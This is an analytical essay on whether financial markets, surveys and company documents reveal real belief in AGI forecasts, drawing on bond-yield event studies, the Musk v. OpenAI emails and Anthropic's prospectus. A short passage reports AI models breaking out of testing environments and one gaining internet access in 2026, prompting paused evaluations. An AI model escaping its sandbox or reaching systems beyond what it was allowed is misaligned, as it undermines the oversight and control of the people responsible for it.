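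Over a longer period, researchers' forecasts have moved towards the public's. In 2016 researchers gave even odds of human-level AI within about 45 years, using a stricter definition than the one given to Americans in a survey two years later. By 2023 they had brought that date forward to 2047, and they gave a 10 per cent chance of it happening by 2027. The public may only have guessed, and may still prove wrong, but the researchers' largest shift came in the year that ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, when they could try the new models themselves. Someone who ignored executives and followed only these surveys would also have shortened her timeline.

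## What stock and bond prices show

Fund managers can say in a survey that AI shares are in a bubble and still keep them, so it helps to examine prices and trades as well as survey answers. In an event study, economists compare how a price moved around an announcement with how it normally moves. They average the difference over many announcements, so that unrelated news tends to cancel out. The result shows how far the announcements moved prices on average, but not why. Buying a share pushes its price up just as much whether the buyer believes the announcement or expects other people to believe it.

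### Investors in the dot-com boom

In the late 1990s a company could raise its share price by changing its name. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau studied 95 companies that adopted internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74 percentage points more than normal. Companies that did little business on the internet gained about as much as those that did a lot. The researchers found no decline afterwards, but that doesn't show the new prices were right, since internet shares kept rising until March 2000.

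Cooper, Gulen and Rau (2005) found a similar effect among mutual funds in *Changing Names with Style*. In the year after a fund renamed itself to match a fashionable investment style, it took in about 28 per cent more money, relative to its size, than expected, but its performance did not improve. Funds whose holdings didn't fit the new name attracted about as much money as those whose holdings did, although investors could have looked the holdings up.

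Large investors discount biased advice more than small investors do, according to *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?* (2007) by Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar. Stock analysts rate shares too generously, especially when their own bank has helped the company sell them. Using New York Stock Exchange records, the researchers attributed trades below $20,000 to small investors and trades above $50,000 to large ones. Large investors bought after a "strong buy" rating, did nothing after a "buy" and sold after a "hold", as if each rating were one step worse than stated. They discounted even more when the analyst's bank had a stake in the sale. Small investors took the ratings literally, buying after both "buy" and "strong buy" and doing nothing after "hold".

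Kartik and colleagues modelled this kind of mixed audience, in which some listeners correct for exaggeration and others take it literally. Professionals can learn that an analyst's "buy" means "hold" because analysts issue thousands of ratings a year on a fixed scale, but people get no such practice in interpreting AGI forecasts.

Professionals who see through exaggeration may still choose to profit from it. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) examined the shareholdings that 53 hedge fund managers reported from 1998 to 2000. The funds invested heavily in technology shares during the boom but cut their holdings of particular shares before those shares fell, so they gained from the rise and avoided much of the crash. Stanford GSB (2005), Nagel's business school at the time, says the managers were well aware that the market was overreacting.

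The funds' awareness of the bubble is inferred from their trades. A manager who believed in each company until its prospects worsened would have bought and sold in much the same way. Still, the funds sold one share after another before its price fell, which is easier to explain if they already thought the prices were fragile. This is the best evidence that investors ride bubbles, as Abreu and Brunnermeier's model predicts.

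Fund managers also took a risk by staying out of the dot-com boom. Julian Robertson's Tiger fund refused to buy technology shares, lost clients, and announced its closure in March 2000, the month the market peaked. George Soros's Quantum fund bought technology shares and lost heavily when they fell that spring.

### Companies that talk about AI

Talking about AI has had a much smaller effect on share prices than a dot-com name once did. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) used executives' prepared remarks to investors and employees' CVs to compare AI talk with AI hiring at 721 American companies from 2016 to mid-2024. Before 2019, companies that talked more about AI went on to hire more people to work on it. Since then, talk has not predicted hiring.

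A summary poster by Li reports that a company's shares gained an extra 0.2 per cent over three days when it talked about AI one standard deviation more than usual. Within a year the gain had turned into a loss of 1.9 per cent. Extra AI hiring had no immediate effect on the share price, but it was associated with a gain of 9.3 per cent over the following 12 months. In the 2025 paper, however, talk was still associated with higher returns up to a year later, and investors eventually penalised only companies that talked about AI without hiring for it.

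Companies had the strongest reason to exaggerate when they were about to sell new shares, as Stein's model of inflated profits predicts. Executives who spoke to investors within a week of a sale talked far more about AI, but their companies did not hire more people for AI work. Investors rewarded this talk roughly seven times as much as usual. Chief executives whose wealth depended heavily on the share price also talked more about AI after ChatGPT's launch, without a matching rise in hiring.

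More funds that specialise in AI held a company's shares when it talked about AI, but this effect almost disappeared if the company did no AI hiring over the following year. Other institutional investors were less consistent in discounting AI talk that wasn't followed by hiring.

*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) found a similar sequence in China, where AI talk lifted share prices around earnings reports and the shares of companies that had overstated their AI work later fell. The effect was brief in both countries, much as one would expect if some investors believed the talk and others corrected the price later. But these studies concern companies' claims about their own use of AI, and Li left out technology companies. Investors can check within a year or two whether a manufacturer has exaggerated its AI hiring, but they can rarely check a predicted date for AGI that soon.

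### Why AGI should affect interest rates

The share price of an AI company is an unreliable guide to whether investors expect AGI, because it also depends on which companies will capture the profits. Government bonds avoid that problem, since a US Treasury bond pays fixed sums whatever happens to OpenAI or Nvidia. Its yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding it until the government repays it, and falls when the bond's price rises.

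Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors who expected AGI soon would demand higher yields, whether they hoped for great wealth or feared extinction. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so a borrower has to offer them more. People who may be dead in ten years also have less reason to save. A simple textbook version of this idea is

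real interest rate ≈ *ρ* + *γg* + *p*

Here *ρ* measures impatience, *g* is the yearly growth in consumption, *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer, and *p* is the yearly chance of extinction. Suppose *ρ* is 1 per cent and *γ* is 1. Growth of 2 per cent a year then gives a real (after-inflation) interest rate of about 3 per cent. If AGI raised growth to 10 per cent, the rate would be 11 per cent. If people instead expected 2 per cent growth and a 2 per cent yearly chance of extinction, it would be 5 per cent.

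Actual rates were far lower. In the original online version of the argument, Chow and colleagues noted that the real rate on 30-year American debt was 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022. In 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year bond with a real rate of −2.4 per cent, so its buyers accepted a guaranteed loss of purchasing power. The researchers concluded that markets did not expect AGI within the next few decades. Three years later, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still explaining why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth.

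The argument depends on growth strongly affecting interest rates. Chow and colleagues found the expected link when they compared countries, but several other studies have found a weak or even negative link.

### Bond yields around AI releases

A low interest rate can have many causes, so changes in rates when investors learn something about AI are more informative. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) measured these changes for 15 model releases in 2023 and 2024. In July 2026 they extended the study to 30 release dates for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

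Long-term yields fell around these releases, the opposite of what the simple theory predicts for good news about AI. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the movement began in the two or three weeks before a release, perhaps because outsiders had already seen some of the models. METR, which tests AI systems, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did, for example.

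The researchers also asked whether each release was good news about progress. They looked at when users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, expected a "general" AI system. To qualify, a single system would have to pass a demanding conversation test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. The expected date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13.

To test whether chance could explain the falls, Andrews and Farboodi replaced the real release dates 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. The table gives the probability that random dates would produce a change in yields as extreme as the real one, after allowing for the many bonds they tested.

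| Releases | From 15 trading days before to 15 after | From 30 trading days before to 30 after |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 4% | 13% |
| The 17 with an earlier AGI forecast | 0.7% | 4% |
| The 13 with a later AGI forecast | 98% | 74% |

Yields therefore fell mainly when a release made AGI seem closer. The pattern held up in many checks, including comparisons with the dates of central bank meetings and big technology conferences. But the evidence for it is weaker than it looks from the smallest number in the table. A stricter test, which allows for one company's release prompting another's, gave weaker results, and leaving out certain pairs or trios of releases made the falls statistically insignificant.

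Oddly, yields didn't rise around the 13 releases that seemed disappointing. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, forecasters became slightly more confident on average, even around those releases, that human-level AI would arrive before 2040.

### What the fall in yields might mean

In the 2025 version, Andrews and Farboodi read the fall mainly through the simple theory. Lower yields then meant that investors expected slower growth in consumption, or thought both extinction and limitless abundance less likely. Andrews told MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* that he had thought growth expectations might rise and found the fall "very, very surprising". (The article says that bond prices fell, but when yields fall, prices rise.)

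The simple theory also implies implausibly large effects. In the 2026 version, it implies that each release cut expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points over all 30 releases, which is most of a rich country's normal growth. The researchers now call the theory's assumptions restrictive and list several other explanations, but say they can't distinguish between them with their data.

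*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an April 2026 paper by Kung and Paron with Hanno Lustig, argues that Treasury yields should fall when growth prospects improve. The government repays its debt out of taxes, and faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending. Official US budget estimates suggest that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points more slowly each year for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion but mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Good news about AI would therefore make the government better able to repay, so investors would accept a lower yield.

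They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly growth would lower yields by about 0.7 points if investors fully allowed for it. They also estimate that yields fell by an average of 0.09 points over fifteen days around releases. If their figures are right, investors need only have raised their growth forecasts by about 0.013 percentage points per release, an ordinary improvement far smaller than the growth expected from AGI. This reading therefore weakens Andrews and Farboodi's conclusion, in both versions, that investors take seriously the possibility of AI transforming the economy.

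Evidence from other markets gives Kung and Paron little support. If American debt had become safer, insurance against a government default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in its price. Congress could also use the extra revenue for tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s.

AGI could also lower interest rates by making some people poorer. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, who models an economy in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. In models of this kind, the gains go mostly to people who own shares. Workers who own few shares and fear for their wages want safe savings, so they accept low returns on bonds. On this account, yields could fall because investors expect AGI, whereas in the simple theory a fall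 would mean that they don't.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) covers 47 releases, including 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Bond yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release but rose by about as much around the median open one. The average change over all releases was close to zero. There was also no clear difference between releases that moved AGI forecasts earlier and those that moved them later, the distinction Andrews and Farboodi emphasise. If bond traders were reacting only to how close AGI seemed, it should not matter so much whether people could download the model, so perhaps they were reacting to who would profit from it.

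### Share prices after AI releases

Share prices also respond to new models, though they don't always rise. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured each company's exposure to AI by how closely its share price had moved with growth in AI use. They used records from January 2024 to April 2026 from OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to more than 400 models. In the five days around releases by leading AI companies, the most exposed shares outperformed the least exposed by 1.7 per cent. After the researchers allowed for well-known patterns in share returns, the difference was 0.9 per cent, though that estimate is less certain.

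The most exposed shares gained an extra 0.34 per cent a week even when no leading company released a model, so excitement about product launches does not fully explain their advantage. The advantage also did not shrink when the researchers allowed for how often people searched for AI on Google. Investors seem to have been learning gradually which companies AI would help. But the records cover little more than two years, and nearly all of that period was good for AI companies.

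Andrews and Farboodi, by contrast, found no clear change in the S&P 500 index or in Nvidia's share price around the 30 releases they studied. The two findings are compatible because a new model can help some companies at the expense of others without moving the whole market, and because Nvidia's shares rose so much over those years that they often show gains around random dates too.

Investors sometimes wait for evidence before they react to a company's claims. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January. By then investors had user figures and outside analyses, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). They were reacting partly to DeepSeek's claim that it had trained the model very cheaply, and they sold Nvidia shares heavily because they feared AI companies would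 need fewer chips. An advance in AI can therefore lower the share prices of companies that investors buy in the hope of profiting from AGI.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) cautions against reading too much into heavy trading. Trading in companies that sell services roughly doubled around a piece of AI news on 24 February 2026. But it also roughly doubled in the comparison group, which the news should have affected less, so something besides the news may have driven much of the increase.

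### Nobody has isolated the forecasts

A new model lets people see what AI can do, while a chief executive's predicted date for AGI may give them no new information. Bond yields could therefore fall after every model release even if traders ignored everything Sam Altman said about the future.

The best-known forecasts make poor subjects for an event study because their effect on prices is hard to separate from that of other news. Masayoshi Son made his at the launch of Stargate, so any rise in share prices that day could have come from the promised investment. Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" came with the release of GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on the Sunday of a holiday weekend, and by the time American stock markets reopened on Tuesday, investors had had four days to think about Astra.

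The least ambiguous case is a forecast that hurt the speaker's own company. In February 2026 the head of CBRE, a commercial property company, told analysts that AI could reduce demand for offices in the long term. CBRE's shares fell 20 per cent in two days, even though the company had just reported higher profits than expected, according to a Bloomberg analysis that Longport reposted. An executive gains nothing by talking down his own business, so investors had good reason to believe him. But they were selling shares in many companies that month for fear of AI, and CBRE's might have fallen without the remark.

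AGI forecasts could easily move share prices a little without anyone being able to prove it. To test for an effect, researchers could collect forecasts made on days without a product launch or a funding announcement. If a group of AI shares typically moves 2 per cent a day for unrelated reasons, they would need about 125 forecasts to have a good chance of detecting an average effect of 0.5 per cent, and nearly 800 to detect one of 0.2 per cent, the size Li found for AI talk.

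### The money and who could lose it

Investors have committed very large sums, whatever their reasons. Nine big technology companies spent about $600 billion on capital projects in a year, though not all of it was for AI (Pound Sterling Live, 2026). Goldman Sachs expects AI spending to reach $7.6 trillion over five years, and a Reuters columnist cited that figure in 2026 to help explain rising share prices and borrowing costs.

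At first the companies paid mostly from their own profits, so their shareholders carried the risk. The companies now borrow much more. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reported in June that, by Morgan Stanley's count, technology companies had raised $250 billion of debt since the start of the year. Goldman Sachs counted $489 billion of AI-related debt for part of 2026, compared with $322 billion for all of 2025.

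A small chance of a huge payoff from AGI can justify buying a company's shares but not its bonds, because a lender gets only the agreed interest even if the company builds AGI. Suppose a data-centre company's bond pays 6 per cent a year when a Treasury bond pays 4.5 per cent, and a lender expects to recover half her money if the company fails. The company's bond has the higher expected return as long as the chance of failure is below about 2.7 per cent a year. The lender therefore needs to believe that the company will be able to pay its debts, and she may think so because it sells advertising or cloud computing.

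Pension funds and insurers buy many corporate bonds, so some of the risk falls on people who never chose to invest in AI. Some companies borrow from private lenders instead of selling bonds. Those loans more often have variable interest rates, according to the Dallas Fed (2026), so the borrower also carries the risk that rates will rise. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) notes that bond investors have charged many big technology companies a higher premium over the Treasury rate since borrowing accelerated in the autumn of 2025, though this premium is only approaching what ordinary sound companies pay.

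All this borrowing also makes it harder to tell from government bond yields whether investors expect AGI. In May 2026 the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds reached its highest level since 2007, which under Chow and colleagues' theory could mean that investors had begun to expect AGI. Analysts quoted by Reuters attribute part of the rise to AI companies competing with the government for lenders' money, and part to fear of inflation. MSCI doubts that the competition matters so much, because investors treat AI companies' bonds less and less as a substitute for Treasury bonds.

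### Why high spending does not prove belief in AGI

A company can justify a new data centre without expecting AGI if customers will pay enough for today's products. Suppose the $600 billion bought equipment that lasts six years, and investors want a 10 per cent return. The equipment would have to bring in about $138 billion a year after running costs. A group of the world's largest companies could plausibly earn that from cloud computing, better advertising and AI subscriptions.

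Customers are using the products. Borri and colleagues estimate that AI models worldwide process 5 to 7 quadrillion tokens (short pieces of text) a month. Around half of the use they could observe in detail came from agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Heavy use doesn't guarantee profit, because the price per token has been falling and a company can lose money on a popular product. Still, a director who approves a data centre because the existing ones are full is responding to demand that already exists.

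The spending that Goldman Sachs expects would be harder to justify with present products. On the same assumptions, $7.6 trillion of equipment would have to earn about $1.7 trillion a year after running costs. Companies planning on that scale must expect AI to become far more useful than it is now, or fear what will happen if a rival spends more. But AI could become far more useful and still fall well short of doing most of the work people do.

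In a 2026 paper cited by Andrews and Farboodi, Jessica and Jonathan Wachter argue that spending on this scale implies high expectations for the growth of the whole economy, though with great uncertainty. They combine the spending figures with the industry's own forecasts, so their result depends partly on the claims that investors are trying to judge.

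## What company documents and conduct show about belief and incentive

High share prices and heavy spending would look much the same whether AI executives believed their forecasts or merely profited from them. Private emails, contracts and personal decisions can be better evidence of what they believe, but only when a sincere executive would have acted differently from a cynical one, which is often not the case.

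### Private words before the fortunes

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI led to the release of emails from the years before the company had anything to sell. The compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* opens with one from May 2015, seven months before OpenAI's launch. In it, Sam Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that someone other than Google should develop it first. Altman was courting a rich backer, so he had a reason to make AI sound important. But they founded OpenAI as a nonprofit, which would be an odd choice if they only wanted to get rich from a story about AI.

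In February 2016 Musk told his colleagues that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years. He was urging them to move faster, and said he preferred to overestimate competitors. Ilya Sutskever replied that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit. Sutskever depended on Musk's money, and a salesman in that position would be unlikely to lower his funder's expectations.

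Seventeen months later, in a July 2017 email to Musk and Greg Brockman, he was much bolder. He expected AI hardware to become ten times faster every year. In as little as four years, he wrote, each overnight experiment would use so much computing power that, with the right algorithm, there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He thought finding the algorithm would take another two to four years, which put AGI between 2023 and 2025, and that the hardware would cost less than $10 billion. He also asked for about eight times as many processors and raised the question of where to find the money.

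The email was therefore also a pitch, even though the public never saw it, and Sutskever's timeline had shortened just as OpenAI's need for money grew. But he also told Musk that OpenAI would "completely solve" adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a neural network, by the end of August. Musk could check that within seven weeks, and OpenAI did not solve it. Someone knowingly exaggerating would have picked a claim that was harder to check. Sutskever seems to have been overconfident in private as well as in public.

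Brockman's private notes are more awkward for OpenAI because they leave little doubt that he had a financial motive five years before ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reports that in September 2017 he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In May 2026 he testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). But the notes don't show that he thought AGI was a fiction, since a person who expected to build the most valuable technology in history might well ask what his share would be.

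Both sides chose which documents to publish, so the record is incomplete. The dispute was mainly about whether OpenAI's founders had misled Musk by promising to keep it a nonprofit, and KQED reports that the court ruled against him. Still, Musk's lawyers were trying to prove fraud, so they would have had good reason to use an email in which a founder dismissed AGI as a sales story. The private notes they emphasized most were about money and control.

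### What the funders believed

Microsoft's emails show how its executives reacted to a pitch from OpenAI. In August 2017 Altman asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for computing power worth about $300 million at list prices, to train an AI that could play the video game Dota 2. Altman predicted "major new breakthroughs". Nadella told colleagues that, from what Musk was telling everyone, OpenAI was on the verge of "some big AGI breakthroughs". Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, replied that he had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026). Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, as being "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI".

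Microsoft turned the request down, but in July 2019 it invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Altman said in the joint announcement that creating AGI would be "the most important technological development in human history". Microsoft's executives gave one another more ordinary reasons. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of the court documents and found that Scott had written that he "got very, very worried" when he saw how far ahead Google was in training models. Nadella testified that he and Scott also thought OpenAI's work on language models was more promising than other approaches. Amy Hood, the finance chief, expected most of the money to come from selling cloud computing to OpenAI.

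Executives at Microsoft had heard the AGI claims, discounted them heavily, and later invested for reasons that didn't require believing them. One executive's worst case, described in the earlier emails, was that OpenAI would leave for Amazon and then produce "some big new innovation" that a competitor would share. A small chance of that was enough to keep Microsoft interested. The AGI talk still helped attract to OpenAI the researchers whose work Microsoft eventually wanted.

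Microsoft wanted evidence it could check before making a later investment in OpenAI. Altman had told staff that Microsoft needed to see $100 million in revenue before investing as much as $10 billion more. Mira Murati, then a senior manager at OpenAI, recorded in 2022 that this was the goal people inside the company mentioned most.

In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a document Anthropic had used to raise money. In it, the company predicted that its future models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". The timeline mattered to the pitch because it made waiting look dangerous. An investor who accepted it would expect a stake in the winner to be far more expensive later, and a stake in a loser might be worthless.

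Anthropic still describes its business as a race. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, identifies the core of the plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. Three years of consistency fit both a sincere belief and a pitch that kept working. The forecast looks doubtful so far. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, so the leaders were still within reach of each other.

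### Employees with a stake in the claim

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft prepared to hire the staff and estimated that this would cost about $25 billion, including matching their pay and unvested shares. That is more than $30 million for each of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees. Most of them threatened to leave unless Altman returned. They may have been loyal to him, but they also stood to lose a great deal if the company collapsed.

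Employees with stakes like these gain when outsiders expect AGI sooner. In the earlier example of a bet on a small chance, the shares became worth 15 per cent more for each year sooner that AGI was expected. On those assumptions, an employee with $5 million in shares gains $750,000 on paper if buyers come to expect AGI a year sooner. She can benefit without saying anything misleading herself, but she has little reason to correct an executive who does.

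Share options, which give employees the right to buy shares later at a price fixed now, are a risky form of pay, and an employee whose job already depends on the company should usually prefer cash. In *Employee Sentiment and Stock Option Compensation* (2007), Nittai Bergman and Dirk Jenter found that companies granted more options to ordinary employees after their shares had done well, when employees were likely to be too optimistic about the future.

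Employees' optimism alone doesn't make it profitable for a company to pay them in equity. Suppose an engineer thinks a package of shares is worth $150,000 when its fair value is $100,000. If she can buy the same shares on the stock market for $100,000, she won't give up more than $100,000 in salary for them. The company gains only if the market price is also too high, or if employees value its options above anything they can buy elsewhere. An unlisted AI company comes close to the second case, because most people can't buy its shares. It could offer the engineer up to $150,000 less in salary and gain up to $50,000. Rival AI companies limit that gain by bidding for the same engineers.

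A company can therefore gain from its employees' belief in AGI even if its leaders don't share that belief. Leaders who did share it would probably offer the same pay package, so the package is poor evidence of what they think. How they handle their own shares is better evidence.

The study Bénabou cited is *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, a 2014 paper by Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong. It compared 400 managers who packaged mortgages with 400 lawyers and 400 analysts who covered other kinds of company, and found that the managers bought homes near the peak of the market. The result points to belief rather than deceit, but it doesn't rule out deceit by some managers, since an average can hide a few who knew better, and people also buy houses to live in.

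In October 2025, OpenAI let current and former staff sell shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. They sold $6.6 billion worth, although the company had authorised sales of $10.3 billion. Staff who thought the price was absurd would probably have sold all they could. Those who kept their shares may have believed in AGI, or they may have expected a bubble to push the price higher. Selling is just as ambiguous, because a sincere believer with nearly all her wealth in one company has good reason to sell some of her shares.

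Anthropic's job listings are weak evidence that its coding forecast was hype. When Dario Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would soon write 90 per cent of code, Marcus pointed out that Anthropic was advertising many jobs for software engineers, which he thought exposed the forecast as hype. But the company would want more engineers if AI made each of them more productive, and Amodei later said that some of its engineers had stopped writing code themselves and kept their jobs.

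### A resignation and two kinds of restraint

Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) quotes his warning that AI companies would "soon" have superhuman systems able to "hack anything", and that progress was not slowing. Coxon objected to the companies' conduct but agreed with their leaders that very powerful AI was close. An employee who thought the forecasts were nonsense would have had good reason to stay quiet and wait for the share offering.

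His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, though not proof. Employees who leave usually keep the shares they have earned, and his posts made him well known, which some would count as a reward. The resignation is weaker evidence that he was right. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join these companies, and those who change their minds rarely get news coverage when they leave. Years among like-minded colleagues may also have strengthened his belief.

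Colleagues who publicly agreed with Coxon took a different risk because they still worked at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger said that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). An admission that the company lacks a plan for controlling its product is hard to use in an advertisement, though some readers suspected marketing. The episode also drew attention to conduct that fits the warnings less well. *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic had removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks.

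Amodei's calls for a slowdown are easier for a cynic to explain. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. Days later, it suggested in a blog post that slower AI development might benefit the world if the company's global peers agreed to it and the agreement could be enforced. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put the company's value at $965 billion at the time and noted that critics had long accused it of "doom marketing". *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the heads of several AI companies joined the call in September.

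The slowdown calls show little about what executives believe. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic made clear in its prospectus that it would not slow down by itself. A company gives up almost nothing by proposing a slowdown that binds nobody until everyone agrees. If it is in the lead, it could even benefit, because a general slowdown would make it harder for others to overtake. But a sincere executive might set the same condition, since stopping alone could hand the lead to a less careful rival.

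OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are evidence that it took the risks of its existing systems seriously, but they are much weaker evidence of when it expected AGI. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both said that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained access to real computer systems, and both paused some evaluations. OpenAI later stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This left expensive equipment idle while competitors carried on. But a company that doubted AGI was near might have done the same to avoid lawsuits after a break-in.

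### The Mythos dispute

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public and instead let a small group of trusted partners use it to find security flaws. Sceptics suspected that the model wasn't ready and that the company was building interest before its share offering. Supporters replied that the company was giving up a large amount of sales revenue.

Both enthusiasts and sceptics could cite Anthropic's test results for Mythos. Given a simplified copy of the Firefox browser without some of its defences, Mythos turned bugs into working attacks 72 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for an earlier model. But it nearly always relied on two bugs that Firefox's makers had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those bugs, Mythos fully succeeded only 4.4 per cent of the time. Some enthusiasts repeated the 72 per cent figure without the 4.4 per cent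 one. Anthropic had published both, though, and a company interested only in excitement would have had good reason to leave out the lower figure.

It isn't clear how much money Anthropic gave up by holding back Mythos. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company has admitted underestimating how much computing power it would need. If it lacked the chips to serve Mythos to everyone, holding the model back would have cost it little. Internal records of the model's readiness and spare computing capacity would help settle the dispute.

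Talk of danger later became a commercial problem for Anthropic. In June it released a public version of Mythos, Fable 5, and within days the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals on national security grounds. Sherwood News reports that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and played down the security weakness that officials had cited. A cynic could point out that the company minimised a danger as soon as it threatened sales, but Anthropic could consistently believe that Mythos was dangerous in general and that this particular weakness was minor.

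### AGI as a contract term

Musk testified that OpenAI's founders had discussed a for-profit arm that would cease to exist once they had "figured out" AGI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI's later agreement with Microsoft licensed only technology that fell short of AGI, and let OpenAI's board decide when the company had reached it.

OpenAI's board had a reason to declare AGI early, because a declaration could free its best models from Microsoft's licence. The leaked test for AGI, which required $100 billion in profit, made an early declaration harder. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration. The following spring they removed the clause that could have ended Microsoft's access to those models. GeekWire reports that Microsoft kept a licence until 2032, but it was no longer exclusive, and OpenAI became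 free to sell its products through any cloud provider.

If OpenAI's leaders expected AGI within months, the right to withhold it from Microsoft, their largest partner, should have been extremely valuable, so giving it up could be a sign of doubt. But they also gained something immediately, since Amazon quickly moved to offer OpenAI's models. Microsoft's motives are also unclear. It may have thought AGI was near, or it may have feared only that OpenAI would announce it. Because the companies settled everything in one package, outsiders can't tell how much either valued the AGI clause.

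### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic made its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), public on 26 October 2026. It offers new shares from the company and existing shares from some current shareholders. Buyers can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so its wording makes a useful comparison with what Amodei has said elsewhere. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quote the relevant passages.

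| Subject | Amodei in public | Anthropic in its prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | A 10 to 25 per cent chance that AI destroys humanity | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Speed of progress | About even odds of a "country of geniuses" within one to three years | The company may not notice "a significant acceleration" until after it has happened |
| AI's share of the work | AI writes 90 per cent of the code at Anthropic | Its models write "a large and growing share of our code" |

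The risk factors make claims similar to Amodei's, but replace his numbers with "could", "may" and "large". Mills calls them the wildest risk factors in the history of share offerings, while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays the danger down and tries to sound like a normal company. Both have a point, since the warnings are extreme compared with other companies' but mild compared with Amodei's own.

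The length of Anthropic's risk factors is poor evidence that the company believes them. Mills puts them at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. Lawyers add warnings because investors find it harder to sue over a risk they were warned about, so a company that privately dismissed the risk of extinction might still include it. But if talk of doom were mainly a way to impress investors, one would expect Anthropic to be most dramatic when selling them shares.

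A prospectus's statements about the present are stronger evidence than its forecasts. Under American law, investors can sue a company over an important false statement in its prospectus without proving intent to deceive. Anthropic's statement in its prospectus that its models already do much of its coding and a growing part of its research is therefore better evidence than the same claim in an interview.

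Anthropic's spending commitments are also hard to fake. It has promised about $750 billion for computing, by Mills's figure, and must make some of the payments even if it loses its customers. In 2017, Sutskever thought the hardware for AGI would cost less than a seventieth of that, though Anthropic's sum also covers serving its customers. A company that expected AI to stall would avoid such contracts, but one that expected strong sales of ordinary software might sign them. Shareholders who sell at the offering will also have their money before most of the payments are due.

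### Why a vague forecast is safer than a false fact

American courts treat vague praise as "puffery", reasoning that no reasonable buyer relies on it. In 2010, a federal appeals court in California held that it was puffery for Cutera, a laser equipment maker, to describe its employee relations as good. Masayoshi Son's remark that AGI was coming "very, very soon" would probably count as puffery too, because he gave neither a date nor a definition.

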